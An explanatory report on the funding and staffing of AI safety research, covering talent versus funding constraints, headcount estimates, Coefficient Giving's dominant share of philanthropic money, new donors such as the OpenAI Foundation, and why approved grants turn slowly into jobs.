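# Funding, Talent and Jobs in AI Safety Research, Inside and Outside the United States

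## What does it mean to say that AI safety is short of money or short of people?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes law, policy and advocacy as well as machine-learning research. The machine-learning work includes testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack and examining a model's inner workings for the causes of its behaviour. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Many people have the skills for both, and the two overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

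Employers in AI safety say they cannot find enough people, while many applicants say they cannot find jobs. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. It had around 35 employees in the summer of 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger and that METR could already raise the money for this. She said the limit was the supply of people, according to a Chinese report on the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes spending some months applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success. Zurek, who surveyed research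 fellowships for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), reports that many of these paid training programmes, through which newcomers usually enter the field, accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Neither account proves much by itself. Barnes has an interest in attracting candidates, and Garg is one applicant whose suitability an outsider cannot judge. But both accounts can be accurate, and explaining how requires being clear about who the employers are and what "shortage" means.

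### Who employs safety researchers

The best-known employers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They run safety teams alongside much larger capabilities teams and pay for both out of revenue and investment. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research rely largely on donations, much of it from a single philanthropic funder. University researchers usually work in a professor's research group or a small centre, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have set up their own bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which hire under public-sector rules. Other companies sell safety or security work. Goodfire builds tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, and Gray Swan AI works on security.

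These employers get their money from different sources. A donor who gives another million dollars to the field will not normally enlarge a safety team at Google DeepMind or add posts to a ministry's budget. The claim that AI safety is short of money is therefore mostly about non-profits, university groups and independent researchers. The claim that it is short of people can apply to all these employers, since a lab, a government institute and a non-profit may all be trying to hire the same experienced researcher.

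### Two kinds of shortage

People who talk about constraints in AI safety usually mean that more of one input would help more than more of another. An organisation or field is funding-constrained if more money would add more useful work than more suitable people would, and talent-constrained if the reverse is true. People rarely mean a strict bottleneck, as on a factory line where speeding up any machine but the slowest adds no output.

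Both definitions concern the effect of adding a little more money or one more person. Asking which matters more in total would be meaningless, because an organisation needs both to do anything. Because dollars and people are different units, a fair comparison sets one additional suitable person against roughly the amount of money that a hire costs. A suitable person is someone the organisation would want to hire and who could take the job, so even a thousand applications do not relieve a talent constraint if none of the applicants are suitable.

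METR looks talent-constrained by this test. Business Standard reports that after the interview METR secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Even if all 35 employees earned the highest advertised salary, salaries would come to about $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover four years. Computing and other costs would shorten that, but another $500,000 would probably still do less for METR than another good researcher.

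An invented example shows the mechanism. A junior researcher costs $150,000 a year, and each senior researcher can supervise four juniors. Suitable juniors are plentiful, and a separate budget covers the seniors' pay. The number of juniors whom the organisation can usefully employ is then the smaller of two numbers:

juniors employed = min(4 × number of seniors, junior budget ÷ $150,000)

Suppose the organisation has two seniors and $1.8 million, enough to pay twelve juniors. It hires only eight, because two seniors cannot supervise more, and $600,000 goes unspent. Another million dollars would also go unspent, but a third senior would let the organisation hire four more juniors immediately. The juniors it turned away would be right to describe it as an employer with money and no jobs.

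If the organisation has the same two seniors but $900,000, it can hire six juniors and has enough supervision for two more. A third senior would not increase the number of juniors, but each further $150,000 would pay for one more, up to eight. After that, the organisation is short of seniors again. A single grant or resignation can therefore change which constraint holds, so any statement about it goes out of date quickly.

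In practice, a senior can supervise more than four juniors, but each junior gets less attention. Suppose that in a group of five, each does 85% of the work he or she would do in a group of four. The five together then do as much as 4.25 well-supervised juniors. With two seniors and money for nine juniors, the organisation puts five under one senior and four under the other, and gets 8.25 juniors' worth of work. Another $150,000 pays for a tenth junior and raises the total to 8.5. Adding a third senior instead, and keeping the same nine juniors, makes three groups of three and raises the total to 9.

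This organisation is talent-constrained, since the senior adds 0.75 and the money adds 0.25. It would still be right to ask for both. With the senior and the $150,000 together, it has ten well-supervised juniors and gains 1.75, more than the 1.0 from the two separate gains. Money and people each add more when an organisation can also get the other. Someone who says the field lacks money and someone who says it lacks people may be looking at the same organisation and disagreeing only about which would add more.

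An employer can also use money to get more people, though with a delay, by raising salaries, paying for a longer search, or training a promising junior for some years. Whether it can find anyone therefore always depends on the salary and the date, and an employer that offers $90,000 and finds nobody may be short of money. This explanation seems weak for METR. Anthropic advertises $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers, whose work is to make AI systems act as people intend, and OpenAI advertises $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a comparable post, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a report in the Korean newspaper 세계일보. METR's best salaries match those ranges, though it has no shares to give.

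Across a whole field, the answer depends on the job. Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and concluded that programmes produce plenty of young technical researchers, but that there are too few people senior enough to guide them and too few experienced managers and operations staff. She acknowledges that her review is limited because she had been in the field for four months and much of her material comes from a few organisations that publish a lot. But her conclusion closely fits the supervision example, and it would explain why a recent graduate and a research director describe the same job market in opposite ways.

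The answer also depends on the country. Work on American policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and work on European policy in or near Brussels. Some government posts are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance. A policy researcher in Nairobi may be as capable as anyone in Washington and still not count as a suitable candidate under the definition. Posts can therefore go unfilled in one city while researchers in another are unemployed, and neither more money nor more training would solve this.

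### How many people do the work

Stephen McAleese has made the most widely used counts of the field. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022) put it at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. He counted people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out work on problems such as biased software and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed the organisations he knew and estimated the number of researchers at each from staff pages, questions to employees, authors' names on publications and LinkedIn. The totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded up.

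His range for the total was 140 to 761. He got it by adding up all the low estimates and all the high ones, which assumes that every guess erred in the same direction. The likely range is narrower for the listed organisations, but it does not cover organisations missing from the list.

Three years later, McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated a total of about 1,100 FTEs, with 604 at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones. He used a similar method, looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then making what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. For large companies, he relied mainly on their safety research agendas and publications. Some of the entries changed in ways that are hard to accept as accurate.

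| Organisation | FTEs in the 2022 count | FTEs in the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (technical) | 15 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind (technical) | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI (technical) | 20 | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |

The Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge studies many questions about AI and society. In 2022 McAleese cut his figure for it from 10 to 4 after a reader objected that few of its researchers worked on safety in his sense. He must have used a looser definition to reach 25 in 2025, so part of the apparent growth in non-technical work, from about 100 people to 500, comes from a change in what he counted. His technical list became narrower. Its largest entry in 2022 was a group of 80 independent researchers, students and fellows who wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. The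 2025 list has no such entry, although it names a few individuals.

Readers of the 2025 count mostly thought it was too low. One was surprised by how few technical safety researchers it counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese conceded that he might have underestimated both companies and that his approach misses employees who work on safety only part of the time. It also misses academics, because a search for AI safety organisations will not find a professor who studies how to make language models robust in a department without "safety" in its name.

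McAleese's figures for past years had gone up each time he revised them, apparently because he kept discovering people who had already been working in the field. One reader estimated that, if this pattern continues, the true number today would be 50% to 100% higher than his count. But part of the increase comes from a change in his method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that organisations grow steadily from their founding. In 2025 he gave each one its present size for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years, and it also makes his growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff a doubtful guide to how fast existing teams expand.

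There seems to be no count of the whole field for 2026; Zurek looked for a reliable one and did not find it. Olson (2026) gives a count for four companies in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also appeared in full in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The frontier labs would not tell her how many of their people work on safety, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

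McAleese's lists contain 105 people at three of these companies, including policy staff, and nobody at xAI. Replacing his 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from about 1,100 to about 1,370. But the two figures measure different things, because Glass.ai included people who keep AI products secure or stop them from worsening a user's psychosis, as well as temporary fellows and outsiders who take part in bug bounties, which pay for reports of security flaws. The three labs that replied said even Glass.ai's count was too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check unless it publishes its own number.

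Wider definitions give even larger totals. *Safety Research & Resources*, an automatically compiled web page, attributes an estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including lab staff and academics, to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. This figure is second-hand and deserves little weight, though an increase of that size from 1,100 is plausible. 세계일보 reports that LinkedIn found a 91% rise in demand for AI safety staff in a year. LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy and building safeguards into products, so the figure does not show that jobs studying deception in language models, for example, have nearly doubled.

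The same difficulty affects the comparison with capabilities research. In 2022 the writer Benjamin Todd compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on capabilities. McAleese thought the second number was far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a more systematic method for the AI workforce as a whole. It defined which jobs count as AI development and ran a classifier over American job advertisements from 2010 to early 2026. Doing the same for safety would first require agreement on which jobs to include, and an advertisement for a "member of technical staff" may not show whether the job involves safety work.

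Even a rough estimate of the workforce helps in judging applicants' complaints. If the 604 technical FTEs of 2025 grew by 21%, there would be room for about 130 more people in a year, or about 250 if the true workforce were twice as large. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships in 2026. Some will presumably still be students, some will attend more than one programme, and departures will open further posts. Even so, hiring would have to be many times faster than McAleese's trend for most of them to find a job in the field within the year.

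## Who pays for AI safety work, and why does so much of the money come from one funder?

Outside companies and governments, the most common funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff therefore find and assess the projects. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes they cover.

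The best overview of the other donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose compiler calls many of its numbers best guesses from public information. The table uses those estimates except where the funders gave their own totals, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

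| Kind of money | Source | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | New commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Philanthropic | Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Grants it recommends to wealthy donors, and grants from its own funds |
| Philanthropic | OpenAI Foundation | $0 | about $250M | A programme that also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
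| Philanthropic | Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems; may include other causes |
| Philanthropic | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9M | $20M–$40M | Tallinn's grant rounds, for all causes |
| Philanthropic | Schmidt Sciences | $10M | about $20M | Academic safety research, not its larger AI programmes |
| Philanthropic | Long-Term Future Fund | about $3M | closing | Small grants to individuals and new projects |
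| Public | Government programmes | no known total | no known total | Safety institutes and research grants |
| Company | The labs' own safety teams | unpublished | unpublished | Salaries, shares and computing |

Some of the philanthropic figures cover more than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 organisations that SFF chose that year, puts AI's share of the money at 86%. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds university researchers. Its 2026 call for work on detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*.

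Nobody seems to publish a total for government spending on AI safety. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but that was not a yearly budget.

The labs do not publish their safety budgets either, but a rough lower estimate is possible. Glass.ai identified 373 safety staff at four companies. If they earned the $350,000 to $500,000 that Anthropic advertises for alignment researchers, their salaries would total between $130 million and $187 million a year. Some surely earn less, but the labs say the count is too low, and the estimate leaves out shares and computing, which could easily cost more than the salaries. The companies probably spend more on safety than any donor except Coefficient gave in 2025, but they spend nearly all of it on their own employees. A small exception is the AI Safety Fund, which labs and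 foundations finance together. It gave just over $5 million to 11 outside projects in one recent round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### How large is Coefficient Giving's share?

The Bulletin's estimates for 2025 add up to about $554 million. Its compiler attributes $400 million of that, or 72%, to Coefficient, based on public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. With Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, the share is 70%. The list omits some donors, such as the Astralis Foundation and the Navigation Fund, so it overstates Coefficient's share. But even with the lower figure, the share would fall to half only if the list were missing about $200 million, more than three times what Longview, the next largest donor, directed that year. The common claim that Coefficient supplies well over half of philanthropic funding was therefore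 very probably right for 2025.

Coefficient's majority share is less certain for 2026. Its expected $1 billion is 56% of a total of about $1.78 billion, but two of the other estimates are rough. The compiler got Longview's $350 million by doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and an unknown part of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million will go to subjects other than AI safety. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share is 65%. Coefficient is still the largest donor by a wide margin, but other donors are growing too.

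Coefficient Giving's forecast of its AI giving for 2026 rose quickly during the year. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that this giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations takes more staff time than enlarging old ones (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). In May Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior AI grantmakers, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, and more from dozens of other funders whom Coefficient advises (lukeprog, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). By September Coefficient said it was on track for over $1 billion. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

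These figures measure different things. Muehlhauser's $1 billion covers all AI grants, but only the money from Good Ventures. The September figure covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people for the field), and Coefficient does not limit it to one donor. Biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient's technical AI safety team alone gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

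More important for jobs, money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. If Coefficient counts such grants in full when it makes them, part of the $1 billion will pay for work in 2027 and later. Even so, $1 billion would employ about 3,300 people for a year at a total cost of $300,000 each, three times the number in McAleese's 2025 count. In practice, much of it will go to computing and higher pay.

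### How one donor came to dominate

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. It says its early grants went mainly to training programmes and new research centres, and that a shortage of people and the lack of a clear strategy limited what it could fund. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a project by Stanford students who wanted to run a summer programme. The project became MATS, now one of the best-known research fellowships, with about 100 places in each cohort.

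The other donors of that period were small. The Long-Term Future Fund, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2 million in its first round in 2019.

A second large donor appeared in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund. It lasted nine months, until FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Organisations that had planned around its grants lost the promised money, and some also had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would reclaim what they had already spent. Many of these organisations turned to the remaining funders at once, and in 2023 the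 Long-Term Future Fund told its donors that it was unusually short of money.

Tallinn temporarily replaced part of the lost FTX money. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $18 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2023, including $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised for him. The total fell to $24 million in 2024, so a grantee that had replaced its FTX money with a grant from Tallinn in 2023 could not count on receiving the same amount a year later.

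Coefficient then grew much faster than anyone else. Its AI commitments were about seven times SFF's total in 2024 and ten times in 2025. In 2026 they should be more than thirty times SFF's total, if SFF lands in the middle of its own estimate. In his letter, Berger attributes the 2025 jump to better AI models, which had made safety experiments easier, and to his staff's conclusion that the main obstacles were now money and people rather than a shortage of useful research ideas. The concentration of funding seems to have arisen mostly because one very rich couple started early and kept increasing their giving, while their only rival of similar ambition collapsed. Nothing in this history suggests that Coefficient tried to keep other donors out, and it now advises many of them.

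Small donors now have fewer funds to give to. The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, with about $3.7 million left to distribute. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing head explains that other funders now do much of what it did and that its managers have other work they think is more valuable. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes how the two closures forced the charity to change its recommendations to donors. Longview still runs a private *Frontier AI Fund*, which gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, but it invites enquiries from people who want to give over $100,000.

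### What new money has arrived

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within the year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Only part of that is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but he does not say how much will go to each area. Other parts of the foundation fund medical research and community groups. In October it announced $50 million for 163 local non-profits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). They may spend the money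 on any AI tools, or on none.

The model-safety grants could still matter a great deal, because Zaremba wants to pay for independent institutions that test AI models. Their independence would be open to question, though, because an institution that tests OpenAI's models would depend on a foundation whose wealth is largely OpenAI shares.

Much larger sums may come from people who work at the labs. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance in the next several years, through gifts and investments. The Transformative AI Fund's launch post cites a forecast by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could increase what donors intend to give across all causes by $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Even the low figure is about twenty times the Bulletin's total for AI safety in 2026.

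Most of this money has not arrived. Staff who hold shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges it. After a stock-market listing they can sell to anyone, normally after a waiting period. As of 21 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing for their listings, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). There seems to be no public total of what lab staff have given to AI safety so far, and Coefficient Giving says it does not know how much will come or when.

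Not everyone who gets rich from AI will give to AI safety. Reuters reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". That donation is more than twice what Schmidt Sciences gave to safety research in 2025. Brockman has said that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation.

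The expected money already affects what donors do. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, and that a larger field will be able to use later donations better. This seems right if the money arrives. If share prices fall first, the field will have hired for a budget that only Good Ventures can sustain, and will depend on that one donor even more than it does now.

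### What dependence on one funder does

An applicant turned down by a dominant funder has few other funders to ask. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. That policy is reasonable for one donor among many, but it is harsher on applicants when one donor gives more than twice as much as all the others on the Bulletin's list combined, as Coefficient did in 2025.

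Reliance on one funder is riskier for unusual projects. Muehlhauser's colleagues have shifted towards deciding which organisations should exist and recruiting founders for them, and they closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. Funding for an unusual idea then depends on the funder having already thought of it. The Transformative AI Fund presents itself as a remedy because it accepts applications from anyone at any time, typically for less than $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size.

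Funders exclude other work because of legal and reputational worries. The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund writes that some of the grants he most wanted to make were to individuals, companies or projects close to policy advocacy, and created risks for the charity that housed the fund. Over time he changed which grants he would consider. A large foundation with a public reputation may have similar reasons for caution, and grants to recipients abroad can add legal work.

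Tallinn is a natural funder for groups that want strict limits on AI development, since his stated priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. Coefficient prefers to spread its money over work that seems useful in many possible futures. That does not rule out funding such groups, but if Coefficient turns them down, they could still seek money from Tallinn, whose whole budget for 2026 is $20 million to $40 million.

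Organisations that Coefficient funds have to fit their hiring around its decisions. Suppose a non-profit spends $3 million a year and gets 70% of it from one funder. If the renewal comes six months late, the non-profit is short by about $1 million, enough to employ three or four people for a year at $300,000 each. A careful director will keep a reserve or offer short contracts, and will put off hiring until the renewal is certain. Muehlhauser says some good groups have funding gaps because Coefficient gave them money recently and can't examine new requests every few months, or because none of its staff are free to handle their renewal. He also says that some groups want a wider range of donors, and that money from elsewhere is scarcer. These groups may leave posts unfilled while they look for it.

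Longer grants such as Redwood's and Epoch's reduce the problem, but they also make each renewal matter more. Epoch is relying on a three-year grant to roughly triple its capacity. If Coefficient decided in the third year not to renew, few other donors could cover a payroll of that size.

Salaries in the field also depend on Coefficient. Berger notes that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. He was considering higher salaries for his own staff and expected to support similar rises elsewhere in the field. By September, Coefficient was encouraging its grantees to budget for them. Higher pay should help organisations that lose candidates to the labs, but hiring will be harder for small groups without a Coefficient grant, which have to compete with both the labs and Coefficient's grantees.

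A dominant funder's mistakes are also hard to correct, because few others can act on a different opinion. SFF's 2025 round gives some idea of how far informed people can differ. Twelve evaluators worked in three panels. According to the published results, the main panel recommended $12,000 for Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, while the panel on freedom recommended about $1 million. For Metaculus, a forecasting site, the main panel recommended $665,000 and the freedom panel $85,000. These gaps are an imperfect measure of disagreement, because the panels had different remits and an evaluator may hold back when someone else is already offering money. But they do suggest that an organisation's budget can depend heavily on who assesses it.

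New donors may rely on the same opinions as existing ones. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, and those donors relied at least partly on its staff for advice. The field has only a few dozen grantmakers, and they move between funders. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient, now works for the OpenAI Foundation, and Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund, came from another AI funder. If many donors take advice from the same people, a project those people dislike will have trouble getting funding from any of those donors.

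### The case for a single expert funder

Muehlhauser defends Coefficient by pointing to its staff's experience. They have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen the results, and grantees tell them things they would not publish. He says he has specific information that makes him doubt some of the organisations SFF has supported, and he wonders whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. One reader replied that Coefficient should share what it knows with SFF. That would avoid some bad grants, but it would also make the two funders' decisions more alike.

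A large funder can also make larger grants, and decide on them faster, than a group of small funders easily could. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, so Irving did not have to raise the sum from many donors with different deadlines. It also approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This helps founders who are deciding whether to leave a secure job, but it also means that two people can decide a grant.

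Outsiders find it hard to assess how good that judgement is because they cannot see the private information that is supposed to improve it. The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that full-time grantmaking produces deep understanding, since grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. His fund relied mostly on people who did such work and assessed grants on the side. Berger also admits that a funder can fall into what he calls the "strategic funder" trap, where it comes to believe it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost as subcontractors. He still wants his staff to take responsibility for whole problems, and leaves them to find the balance.

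Large donors can keep the advantages of size and still let other people choose which projects to fund. SFF asks several evaluators to rank projects, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. He also made $9.7 million of his 2025 grants conditional on matching gifts from others, partly so that the recipients would depend on him less. Lightcone Commons, a platform that the programmer Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, extends the method to several donors, who each choose which evaluators to trust and split the cost when they want to fund the same project. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, is one of the donors to its first round, so some of his money now reaches projects through evaluators who don't work at Coefficient. The round totals $15 million to $25 million across all donors, or about 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

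## If money is available, why does it not become jobs?

A donation pays a salary only after a funder has chosen a project and the project has hired someone, so donors can have billions of dollars to give while a small non-profit runs out of cash. Much of the confusion about funding comes from mixing up money that donors intend to give, money that funders have approved, and money that a particular applicant can apply for.

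The largest sum by far is the money that donors intend to give. Anthropic has now listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Rich people also usually give slowly. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in earlier waves of new wealth they gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year, while Ransohoff's forecast assumes about 10%. At the earlier rate, $112 billion would provide $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion a year for all causes together, compared with about $11 billion at 10%.

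Approved money is closer to paying salaries, but part of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is meant for later years. Grantees that plan to grow must also first find people to hire.

The amount open to applications is usually much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to applicants anywhere in the world and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. Its deadline was 25 January 2026. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who had just left Coefficient's governance team, writes that Coefficient then paused the programme, partly to free its staff for other work. Governance researchers had one fewer place to apply that spring, even though Coefficient expected to commit about three times as much that year as before. The Transformative AI Fund was open to everyone, but its first $1 million would cover fewer than seven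 grants at the top of its usual range.

### From proposal to salary

Before a grant can be made, the funder and the applicant have to find each other, which can be difficult. Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, says that most opportunities circulate in private emails and Slack channels, and that an outsider can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. Applicants may fill in five forms with the same questions, and each funder then repeats the same research. Brooks is building a public database to fix this, so he has a reason to stress the problem.

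A grantmaker then investigates, and can do more than accept or refuse the proposal. Hazell describes asking applicants for a different budget, suggesting an extra hire, or making the second half of a grant depend on results from the first. He regularly saw Coefficient reject plausibly good enough proposals, or leave them in the queue, because nobody had time to assess them properly.

At Coefficient, a grant that a grantmaker has recommended now usually needs only one colleague's approval, so it should not wait long. Other funders decide in rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to announce its 2026 recommendations over the autumn, and applicants were guaranteed consideration only if they won a preliminary award called a Speculation Grant. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had one, but that figure excludes applicants who never reached a round because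 they failed to get one. Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses SFF's method for several donors, plans to drop this requirement and hopes to run a round every three months.

When several donors might fund the same project, each may wait to see whether another pays first. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced a 2023 programme to speed up such decisions, called this "donor-chicken". It warned that weeks or months of uncertainty for each application can add up to months between having an idea and starting work. Even after a decision, payment can require legal checks. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, unusual grants, such as those to individuals or companies, took a disproportionate amount of the Long-Term Future Fund's time.

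The organisation can then advertise its posts. The jobs are secure only until the grant needs renewing, typically after a year or two. A Coefficient grantmaker who comments as "cb" says that some renewals go through very quickly, while others take longer because the grantmaker works with the organisation on its plans or helps it make important hires.

Creating an organisation takes more steps. Hazell calls this active grantmaking, as opposed to passive grantmaking, which means responding to applications. The grantmaker studies a field to find a gap, designs a project, looks for a founder, persuades that person to leave a job, and helps with the first months. The founder starts hiring only after that. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, says the field needs dozens of new projects, including more specialised auditors and a credible scorecard for AI companies. He says getting such projects started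 takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications or renewing grants.

Funders do not seem to publish how many hours they spend on each kind of grant, but a hypothetical example shows how much the hours could differ. Suppose that renewing a $10 million grant takes a grantmaker two weeks, and that starting a new organisation with $1 million takes three months. The renewal distributes $5 million per week of work, and the new organisation about $77,000. A funder that shifts from renewals to new organisations will therefore feel short of staff even if its budget stays the same.

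It is unclear whether founders are scarce. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund argues that the field lacks organisations, and that many potential founders choose a safe job over months of uncertain fundraising. Muehlhauser says that founders are hard to find, but that Coefficient can find more by searching longer, often outside its own networks. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek looked for solid evidence of a founder shortage and found none. She thinks there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

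### How long applicants wait

The best public figures on waiting times for grant applicants are old. They come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* gives a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. The mean is higher partly because a few applicants waited a very long time.

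In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund also ran short of money. The discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) quotes the fund's decision to put on hold about 40% of the grants it had judged good enough to fund. One applicant replied that they had received neither a rejection nor notice of a delay. Applicants who hear nothing cannot tell whether the fund is short of money or staff.

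There seem to be no comparable figures for Coefficient's usual response time, the share of proposals it refuses, or the amount it had hoped to give but could not. The Transformative AI Fund promises to report on its speed, starting before the end of 2026. Brooks says big funders take months, and he wants to decide on grants of $5,000 to $50,000 within weeks, but he gives no data on their speed or his own.

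Rejection rates are also hard to find. The blogger Scott Alexander runs a grants programme that covers many subjects besides AI. It funded 42 of 654 applications, or about 6%, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). Alexander told the rejected applicants that he had turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, and others because he didn't have enough money. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether a funder lacked money or the ability to evaluate applications.

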